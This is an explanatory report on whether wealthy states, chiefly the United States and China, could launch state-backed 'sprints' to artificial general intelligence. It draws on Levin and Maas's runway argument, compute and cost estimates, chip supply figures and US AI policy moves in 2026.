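# International stability if a few wealthy states sprint to artificial general intelligence

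## What is an AGI sprint, and why could it unsettle relations between states?

An AGI sprint is a state-backed project that spends heavily to reach artificial general intelligence within a few years, under pressure to beat rivals. The idea comes from a short paper that a politics scholar and a law scholar presented in 2020, and it has since entered debates about how the United States and China should handle advanced AI. The main worry is that states may find it easy to cooperate on AI while none of them believes a sprint would work, but may suddenly stop cooperating once one of them changes its mind.

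### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as capable as humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all of those tasks. Researchers disagree about the exact thresholds. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, counts a system as AGI once it matches the median human on a very broad set of tasks, and as superintelligence only when it outperforms thousands of experts working together for years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a higher bar for AGI, requiring it to perform most cognitive tasks as well as the most competent humans. The paper notes that a few writers think AGI already exists. That dispute is probably due in part to differing definitions. Two governments could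 likewise look at the same system and disagree about whether anyone has reached AGI.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, often counted in individual arithmetic operations (FLOP). Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Multiplied together, these changes increase what they call effective compute by a factor of 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten, or one order of magnitude.

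The other two terms come from the study of war and power. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Robert Jervis gave a classic account in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser points out that states with compatible goals can still end up in competition and even at war.

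A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set the threshold at "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) adopt his definition in *Against racing to AGI*, but doubt that AGI would necessarily give anyone such a lead. Governments can fear a rival gaining one without proof that it would happen, however, and Rendall and colleagues argue that the mere possibility could set off an intense security dilemma and an arms race.

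### Why no budget could have bought a bomb by 1935

When Levin and Maas wrote *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), people were already comparing AI research to nuclear physics in the 1930s. Critics of the comparison had pointed out that AI researchers publish openly, while the bomb makers worked in secret. The science of AGI also looked far less mature than physics had been on the eve of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Levin and Maas accepted both points but argued that neither had to stay true, and they asked what would happen to relations between states when the science matured.

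Levin and Maas think that if the United States had decided in 1932 to look for military uses of nuclear physics, and had spent 4% or even 40% of its gross domestic product (GDP) on the search, it would probably still have had no working bomb by 1935. The basic science was too young for anyone to know what to spend the money on. Ten years later, scientists had identified separate problems, such as enriching uranium, working the metals and shaping the explosive charges, and could assign each one to a different team.

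Levin and Maas describe this change as a growth in *surface area*, meaning the extent to which a research problem can be split into parts that many people and machines can work on at once. The image comes from AI safety researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who ask readers of one guide to imagine lifting a metal cube one metre on each side. The cube weighs about 16,000 pounds and a person can lift about 100, so around 150 people should be able to lift it, but only about ten fit around it.

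A problem with a small surface area may need a handful of very good thinkers to produce a chain of theoretical insights, each building on the last. Hiring a thousand more people does little to solve such a problem, but more money does bring progress on one with a large surface area. Levin and Maas place AI research somewhere between two extremes. One is the time before Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, when resources hardly mattered because nobody had properly formulated the problem. The other is a hypothetical future in which the science is finished and the system only has to be built.

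The history of big government programmes fits this picture reasonably well. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a Congressional Research Service report, compares three of them. The bomb's planners did not know which production method would work, so they pursued two at once, with uranium plants in Tennessee and plutonium plants in Washington state. President Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942, and a plutonium bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. American energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s cost about $118 billion over 35 years, against $22 billion for the bomb, both in 2008 dollars, yet most observers rate it the less successful effort. Stine points to its several, sometimes conflicting goals, whereas the bomb programme had one. Energy research also received a smaller share of the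 economy each year, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a clear goal, but it does suggest that a large total budget is not enough.

### The runway and the sprint

An AGI sprint is a massively funded engineering project that a state launches during the *runway*, the period in which scientists understand AGI well enough that such a project could reach it in a few years. By then, scientists have made the main theoretical breakthroughs, and the open questions are clear enough for engineers to work on.

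Levin and Maas say they have no sharp threshold for how large an AGI sprint would be. Very roughly, they have in mind a programme with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects. It would shorten a path of a decade or more to about the three and a half years that the Manhattan Project took, or at most the eight years that Apollo, the American moon programme, took.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo offer a yardstick for the cost of a sprint. According to Stine's figures, each took about 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year, a share equal to about $80 billion in 2020. Big science projects ordinarily cost far less. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, cost about $475 million a year to build, and several countries shared the expense. The F-35 fighter programme, which is very large by military standards, costs the United States around $16 billion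 a year.

The 0.4% figure is a peak, so it overstates typical spending. Averaged over their full duration, the Manhattan Project cost about $4 billion a year and Apollo about $7 billion, in 2008 dollars. Early budgets are also a poor guide to final costs. The first estimate for the bomb was about $148 million, and it ended up costing $2.2 billion.

In 2020 Levin and Maas judged that private companies could not afford a project on this scale and that it was plausible only for several of the world's wealthiest states. The largest technology companies have since raised their spending above $80 billion, which undermines the claim about companies and complicates the claim that only wealthy states could attempt it.

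A government could sprint by quietly financing private companies and spreading the work over many places, rather than gathering the best scientists at a remote site like Los Alamos, because computing needs less concentrated infrastructure than experimental physics. This makes secrecy easier to imagine, and the Manhattan Project is a precedent for secrecy on a large scale. Stine recounts that congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque in February 1944 while knowing almost nothing about the bomb. The glossary of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes an entry for a "US National Project", a possible Manhattan Project for AI that might aim at superintelligence and a decisive advantage over China.

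### Three places the runway could be

Levin and Maas thought the runway most likely still lay ahead. On this view, the advances of the 2010s were real but did not show that bigger versions of the same systems would reach general intelligence. AI might still lack some basic ingredients of human thought, and until researchers found them, no state could draw up a plan that engineers could follow.

The field might also already be on the runway without knowing it. OpenAI had just released GPT-3, a language model that cost an estimated $12 million in compute to train, less than the combined price of the missiles on one fully armed F-35 and the pilot's helmet. If such a model only had to be larger to become AGI, a rich government could have overtaken OpenAI by spending more. In that case, either no government had noticed, or one had secretly begun a sprint.

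There may also never be a runway, a stage at which enormous funding would help much. Progress might continue at its usual pace until a single cheap discovery, perhaps in mathematics or neuroscience, unlocked abilities that existing machines were already powerful enough to support. Levin and Maas considered this unlikely because the precedents they compared, from the atomic bomb to the Human Genome Project, all came about through large-scale engineering. That argument is weaker than it looks, because they chose those precedents for being giant projects.

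Levin and Maas argued that the runway was still in the future, mainly because of how people were behaving. Almost no leading researchers said they had a full engineering plan for AGI. No AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. There were no credible rumours of a secret state project. This was fair evidence in 2020, but it no longer describes the situation in 2026, and by the same reasoning a flood of money into AI would count against their conclusion. Forecasts have also shortened. Levin and Maas could cite many researchers who expected human-level AI within four or five decades, whereas Rendall and colleagues report that many now expect it within one.

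### When the answer changes from "no" to "yes"

Levin and Maas based their claim about stability on what governments stood to gain in 2020. Cooperation on AI brought good publicity and eased competition, while abandoning it brought modest short-term rewards, such as better tools for cyberwarfare. The largest potential reward, AGI and perhaps a decisive strategic advantage, was distant and uncertain. Governments therefore gave up little by holding back, and Levin and Maas warned that people working on AI governance might mistake this restraint for a more lasting stability. Restraint while AGI is out of reach doesn't show that states would hold back once they could win the race.

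In Levin and Maas's account, governments repeatedly ask themselves whether they could sprint to AGI if they spent enough money, and stability depends on the answer. International agreements can last while the answer is no. Once research has turned AGI into a list of engineering problems, the answer becomes yes, and AGI is suddenly close. Each government can then reason that if it is able to sprint, so are its rivals, and it may start at once to avoid coming second. Levin and Maas call this a classic one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by sprinting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. They think this pressure, another instance of the security dilemma, would affect even states that had never wanted AGI for conquest.

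A government might sprint because it believes AGI may be within reach, even while unsure whether the science is ready, and it might be wrong. In a small precedent, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993 pursuing what would now be called AGI, and it had badly misjudged how near the goal was. Levin and Maas use this example to argue that nine failed sprints would not rule out a successful tenth. Even a failed sprint could do damage, because rivals who saw it begin would have much the same reason to respond as they would to one that later succeeded.

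The claim that a sprint would suddenly become feasible is the weakest part of the argument. Levin and Maas expect an abrupt change if feasibility depends on a few theoretical breakthroughs rather than on inputs that grow smoothly. But Genewein and colleagues name the growth of such inputs, through the scaling of models and data, as the main driver of AI progress over the past decade. They also suggest that the future may be better described as a series of transformative changes than as one great step when AGI arrives. If so, governments' answer to whether a sprint is feasible might shift from "no" to "perhaps" to "yes" over several years, leaving time for talks. That would help diplomacy only up to a point, because a minister may ignore gradual technical progress for five years and then react to it within a week.

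Levin and Maas feared that if states began to sprint, haste could compromise safety, and new rules on immigration, intellectual property and exports could disrupt research outside the state projects. They also feared that an authoritarian government might sprint in secret while democracies missed the signs, and become dominant. Rendall and colleagues, writing six years later about a race between the United States and China, give more weight to war and to the possibility that people lose control of the technology.

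Levin and Maas proposed a shared, public way of judging how near the runway is, and sketched six kinds of evidence it might use. They recognized that such a gauge could itself be dangerous, but thought it better to ask the question openly than to leave each government guessing in private. They may be right. But if a trusted public gauge showed that the runway had arrived, every capable state would learn this at about the same time and know that the others had too. By Levin and Maas's own account of how governments reason, the sprints would then begin, unless states had already agreed on what to do instead.

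## Could a state sprint to AGI now, and which states could pay for it?

A government that wanted to sprint to AGI in late 2026 would know what to buy, which was not true when Levin and Maas wrote in 2020. It would be much less sure that this would be enough to reach AGI. Several states could fund a sprint, but only the United States has the chips for one on the largest scale, and most of those chips belong to companies that already use them for other work.

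### The six signs of a runway in 2026

Levin and Maas listed six signs that would show the science is ready for a sprint. Researchers would be able to name the remaining sub-problems and say how results depend on inputs. Progress would depend more on capital than on rare talent, each obstacle would have several possible ways around it, and experiments would produce results quickly. People with inside knowledge would act as if more money would help.

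Their behaviour has changed a lot since 2020. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest about $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). By Levin and Maas's reasoning, this spending is evidence for a runway. It isn't conclusive, because the companies also expect to earn money from customers and might build many of the same data centres even if they thought AGI was decades away.

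Capital also matters more than it did. Levin and Maas distinguished chips, which money can buy in any number, from discoveries, which it cannot buy. AI models that do research blur this distinction because developers can now use chips to perform research labour. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) collects company figures in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of AI users increased their use of coding agents from around $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 a day by the end of August. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Both companies have a commercial interest in reporting such numbers, and "leads" is a loose term.

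Staff from METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (confidence interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and research done by AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't verify much of the assessment.

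A government would also want to know how much progress a given sum buys. Inputs are fairly easy to track. Our World in Data, using data from the research group Epoch AI, finds that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Many people measure results by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the doubling continued, by the autumn of 2028 a model could complete tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours.

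The speed of this trend is more certain than the level it has reached. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The statistician William Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so Fithian's correction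 casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part.

AI may perform worse on real work than METR's chart suggests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of the chart with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those observed inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. A government that planned its sprint around the chart alone could badly overestimate what its AI would be able to do. The chart also doesn't give the formula that Levin and Maas wanted. It tracks progress as developers add compute, data and ideas together, so it can't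 show what an extra $100 billion would do, and it doesn't show which horizon would amount to AGI.

Experiments give answers faster in some kinds of work than in others. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success, has driven large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, explains that the method is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

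Developers can try more approaches at once than they could in 2020 because they can run many AI agents side by side. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run such agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute grew 2.6-fold. Patel uses the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example of what a wider search might achieve. It dates from 2017, but the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a way to speed up training. If future advances also combine known ideas, thousands of agents could look for them in parallel. Parallel search would help less with an obstacle that needed a wholly new idea.

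Researchers still have no complete list of the sub-problems they must solve to build AGI. Levin and Maas wanted a goal about as clear as detonating a bomb or landing on the moon, but researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI. The closest thing to a plan is to automate AI research first and have the resulting systems solve the remaining problems. This may work, but it is a bet on a method, whereas the atomic bomb's planners in 1942 could name the parts they had to build.

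### Would companies get there first?

Forecasts of AI progress differ enough to change the purpose of a sprint. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel's main argument is that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics in which AI has advanced fastest. Developers want training recipes that work, can test each one, and have needed little new theory in the past 15 years.

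The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Erdil and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo about an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement until it surpasses every human expert. Erdil gave this about a 20% chance of happening before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. His forecast may differ from Patel's partly because full automation is a more demanding standard than matching experts.

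If Patel is right, companies would reach AGI by about the time a three-and-a-half-year sprint begun today would end. A sprint would gain a government little time, though it might still want control of the result. Erdil's median puts AGI about fourteen years away, so a sprint could save most of a decade if money can buy whatever is missing.

### What $244 billion a year would buy

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI how much a national project could speed up the growth of compute. In their scenario, the US government pools the private sector's AI resources in a single project and invests a share of GDP similar to the peak of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The Manhattan Project's share, 0.4%, comes to about $122 billion a year today. For Apollo they used 0.8%, or $244 billion. Their Apollo figure is twice the share that Levin and Maas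 used because it includes all spending on NASA, the US space agency.

Their unit of measurement is the H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. A dollar spent on H100s buys about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second. Berg and Ho assumed that the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, that 80% of it pays for hardware, and that each year's chips offer 30% more computing per dollar than the last. The chips then train a single model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). They run at 40% of their theoretical speed and use 8-bit numbers, which doubles that speed. The sum is:

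0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Berg and Ho also made an estimate from Nvidia's sales. The United States had about $99 billion worth of AI hardware in 2025, and they projected that it would add about $230 billion a year. That would amount to about 27 million H100-equivalents, which they thought could perform around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. The same 40% and 8-bit assumptions as before give a result nearer to 2 × 10²⁹, which is also their headline figure for the end of 2027. A training run of that size would be about 500 times larger than the largest known in mid-2025 and about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's.

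Berg and Ho put the electricity needed at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. That estimate depends heavily on their assumption that hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year. Twenty-seven million actual H100s, with their cooling, would draw about 38 gigawatts at full power. Berg and Ho did not expect power to be the main obstacle. American firms already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation in 2027, and the government could give the project priority access to it. Alternatively, the government could enlarge one of the big sites under construction. Bringing the site at Abilene, Texas, up to 7.4 gigawatts would take around 2% of the state's generating capacity, and doing the same at Homer City, Pennsylvania, would take around 6%.

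Berg and Ho concluded that such a project would put the growth of training compute about two years ahead of schedule, but they also listed reasons for doubt. A government might launch the project only in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, so supplies would be failing just as the project began. Demand on this scale would raise prices. Developers also need trial runs at intermediate sizes, which take time regardless of funding, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had already taken more time and human effort than expected.

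### How those assumptions look at the end of 2026

Even without a national project, the four technology companies' planned investment in 2026 is about three times the $244 billion that Berg and Ho imagined. The chips also seem to be available. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch's count of more than 60 very large AI data centres operating or under construction in July. Together they represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, which implies a world total of about 44 million. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a news report from Taipei, relays Epoch's finding that the United States has acquired 72% of all AI compute since 2022.

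Multiplying the two suggests that the United States has about 32 million H100-equivalents, already more than the 27 million that Berg and Ho projected for the end of 2027. This figure is rough because it combines two datasets and the count of large sites includes unfinished ones. The stock is growing quickly. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

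The giant training run that Berg and Ho projected has not happened. The largest run on record, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Our World in Data. That is less than two and a half times the record when Berg and Ho wrote, and the run they projected would be more than 200 times larger than Astra's. If training compute keeps growing at its historical rate of 4.3-fold a year, companies would reach that size around the middle of 2030. However, about half of the notable models in Epoch's database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute figure, so larger runs may well exist.

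At the speeds Berg and Ho assume, around 136,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.3% of the world's stock, could have trained GPT-6 Astra in 100 days. Companies evidently use most of their chips for other purposes, such as serving customers and running experiments. So the United States probably already has the hardware for a sprint of the size Berg and Ho described, but it is spread across many sites and several owners, and nearly all of it is in use. A project that began now would probably not finish such a run by the end of 2027, because it would have little more than a year to gather the chips and complete progressively larger trial runs.

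### Is a sprint still bigger than what companies do?

Levin and Maas's rough multiple of ten to a hundred times existing projects no longer makes sense when applied to the whole private build-out. The $740 billion is already six times the 0.4% yardstick. Ten times as much would be $7.4 trillion, about a quarter of American GDP, and a hundred times as much would be more than twice GDP, which no government could pay.

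The comparison is a little unfair, because much of the $740 billion pays for cloud services and other business unrelated to reaching AGI. One company's budget for training new models is closer to what Levin and Maas meant by a project. At Berg and Ho's prices, the chips for GPT-6 Astra's training run would have cost about $6 billion. If the chips last four years and the run used them for 100 days, the run's share of the cost was around half a billion dollars, including overheads. Ten times that is $5 billion and a hundred times is $50 billion, both well within the yardstick.

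But a company's research budget also pays for failed runs, small experiments and the coding agents that researchers now use, not just the final training run. Ten times that full budget stays within 0.4% of American GDP only if the budget is below about $12 billion a year. For a hundred times, the limit is about $1.2 billion. If a leading company spends $30 billion a year on research, ten times as much would be about 1% of GDP, a larger share than NASA received at Apollo's peak. The old definition can therefore still work at its lower end, for one company at a time, but it will stop working if research budgets keep growing. Dropping the multiple would lose little, since the rest of the definition does not depend on it.

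### What a government can add besides money

If companies already have the money, a government has to contribute something else, and it could pool their compute. Berg and Ho estimate that merging American resources would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, even if its biggest training run used no larger a share of the total than companies' runs do now. At the historical growth rate, that increase would otherwise take about a year.

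Moving chips from serving customers to research could add much more computing power. A training run that used even 5% of the American stock of chips for 100 days would be more than ten times the size of GPT-6 Astra's. A company can't easily do this alone, because its customers would switch to competitors and it would lose the income that pays for the chips. A government could order every company to do it at once and compensate them. This would disrupt everyone who relies on AI services, and the disruption would grow as more of the economy came to rely on them.

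A government can also have a project's orders filled before others, as the US did for the Manhattan Project by giving it a priority rating. Today the Defense Production Act lets the US government require firms to fill its orders first, and the government invoked the act more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic. Berg and Ho think it could use the act to speed up the supply of gas turbines and to requisition electricity from nearby plants. This would help most where companies have money but must wait for equipment.

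Anthropic told METR that it had made its redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, secrecy probably leaves rival companies each paying to learn things that another already knows, and a merged project could stop some of this duplication. It could also vet staff and guard the finished model with the help of the intelligence services. But if the project kept its teams strictly separate to protect secrets, its researchers could not learn from one another, and much of the benefit of merging would be lost.

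Pooling a country's chips would help a state more if a shortage of compute limits research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) considers whether better AI researchers can keep speeding up progress with a fixed number of chips for experiments. The doubling of pace at Anthropic counts against the strongest claims that they cannot. Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will become a limit later, and notes that some algorithms may prove useful only in very large training runs. If compute does become a limit, a government that controlled most of a country's chips would have a resource for research that even the best company lacked. If research labour can keep improving models without many more chips, a pooled project would have a much smaller advantage.

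### Which states could do it

The table compares four candidates. The last column shows what it would cost each to match the American benchmark of $122 billion a year, using rounded GDP figures of $19 trillion for China, $20 trillion for the European Union, and $1.7 trillion for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates combined.

| Candidate | Share of world AI compute | Source of advanced AI chips | $122 billion as a share of GDP |
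|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% of all acquired since 2022 | American designs, mostly made in Taiwan | 0.4% |
| China | About 10% | Huawei and other domestic firms, plus legal and smuggled imports | About 0.6% |
| Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Part of the remaining fifth or so | American designs, under US export licences | About 7% |
| European Union | Part of the remaining fifth or so | American designs, mostly made in Taiwan | About 0.6% |

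The United States is well ahead, and its lead is growing. It took 78% of the new AI compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何. Its weak point is that firms in Taiwan, which China claims, package nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips. An American sprint would depend on Taiwan if it needed new hardware, but would be less exposed if it relied on chips already installed.

China could afford the yardstick cost almost as easily, and it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but it is held back by its chips. It has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies on less powerful ones. Liang counts three Chinese sites among the 60 or so largest data centres.

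Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output is equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the most favourable end of the estimate, Huawei's output is only 6% of Nvidia's. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which is now four years old.

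Money would not quickly solve China's shortage of AI chips. If an Ascend 950 costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, $122 billion would pay for around six million, four times Huawei's production this year. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside a chip's processor. Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. Using only Chinese-made stacks, Huawei could produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times the domestic supply would cost over $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to about 11% of Nvidia's. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, well below what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in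 2028.

Huawei partly makes up for its weak chips by connecting more of them, and it plans systems of up to 8,192 chips this year. Its software is also a problem. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia's chips.

China is capable of a sprint even with ten per cent of the world's stock of chips, which is more than four million H100-equivalents. If it could gather them all and run them as efficiently as Berg and Ho assumed, in 100 days it could complete a training run about 30 times larger than GPT-6 Astra's. It would probably manage far less, given Huawei's software and the scattered, mixed hardware, but even a much smaller run could beat the current record. If the American government pooled the country's chips as thoroughly, it would have about seven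 times as many, a lead equal to some 16 months of progress at the historical growth rate. China would therefore probably lose to an equally determined United States unless better algorithms made up for its shortage of chips. Its disadvantage is likely to grow for at least the next few years, because Huawei's output is such a small fraction of Nvidia's.

The Gulf states have money and energy. Their sovereign wealth funds hold several trillion dollars, enough to fund a yardstick-sized sprint for some years, even though it would cost about 7% of their GDP each year. But the advanced chips they want are American designs, and the US government decides how many they can import. They could therefore finance or host someone else's sprint much more easily than run their own against American wishes.

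A European coalition would have a large economy but no single treasury. A contribution of $122 billion a year would be about 0.6% of the European Union's GDP but more than half of its common budget, so national governments would have to agree on how to split the cost. Europe has ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, but it has no equivalent of Nvidia. *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (GZERO Media, 2026) describes AI infrastructure as largely under the control of the United States and China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a short time in which to pull ahead by building up such infrastructure. The quickest way for Europe to get enough chips would be to join a coalition that includes the United States, though the project would then hardly be European.

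## Are the United States and China already racing to AGI?

American and Chinese companies are racing to build better AI, and both governments want their country to lead. But neither government is visibly sprinting to AGI. A secret sprint is hard to rule out, especially in China, though public evidence so far suggests a broad contest over chips, markets and military uses.

### What people mean by a race

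People use "AI race" for several kinds of competition and often treat evidence of one as evidence of another. Companies compete for customers, researchers and the best model. Governments compete for a general advantage in AI, which includes better weapons, more exports and wider use at home. In an AGI sprint, a government has the much narrower goal of reaching AGI.

American and Chinese companies are clearly in an intense race, but they would compete like this for profit even if no government cared about AGI. American firms spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and the best Chinese models trail theirs by several months or more, according to Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution. Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. OpenAI, Google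 and Anthropic now share information to prevent it.

The two governments are also competing openly in AI generally. Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, and Beijing is trying to produce its own. President Trump told an AI summit in July 2025 that America had started the AI race and "is going to win it", as NTD's *Trump Releases AI Action Plan, Signs 3 Executive Orders* (2025) reports. This is not enough to show that either state is sprinting to AGI.

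### What Washington has said and done

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). The Commission can only make recommendations to Congress, and two years later neither Congress nor the president has publicly set up such a programme.

The closest US program to a government sprint is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and scientists in one research system. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the aim is to speed up scientific discovery, so the mission is meant to use AI rather than to build AGI. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to 278 projects by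 July, an average of about $18 million each. Even if the agencies spent all of it in one year, it would be about 4% of the annual cost of a sprint on the Manhattan Project's scale. The system could help a later sprint, but most of the country's AI chips would still belong to companies.

Trump's language suggests a sprint more than these budgets do. In September 2026 he declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The home page of *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a government website, reads, "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it."

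On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). On the website, the new term covers data centre permits, chip exports and a competition for schools. The site also promises economic and security rewards to whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem", a goal about market share and standards. The wording is therefore weak evidence that anyone in the administration is trying to build superintelligence in the usual sense.

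Five days after the renaming, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with other officials, including the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Beijing will have noticed, since China's state news agency reported all this the same day (Xinhua, *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts*, 2026). But the Force's duties also include dealing with consumer groups and religious organisations, and it has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). The announcement did not give it a laboratory or a model to train.

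The government's steps in June 2026 had more practical effect. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which requires a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

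Ten days later the administration barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using two of the company's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for every customer. The company announced on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the ban to worries about cybersecurity.

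OpenAI faced similar pressure. On 26 June it confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, but it objected to this as a "long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* come from different political camps, but both conclude that the voluntary scheme is compulsory in practice. The administration reportedly settled the details in early August, but Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) says it had still not published them in mid-October. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the approach a "shadow AI policy" that officials make case by case, without clear rules.

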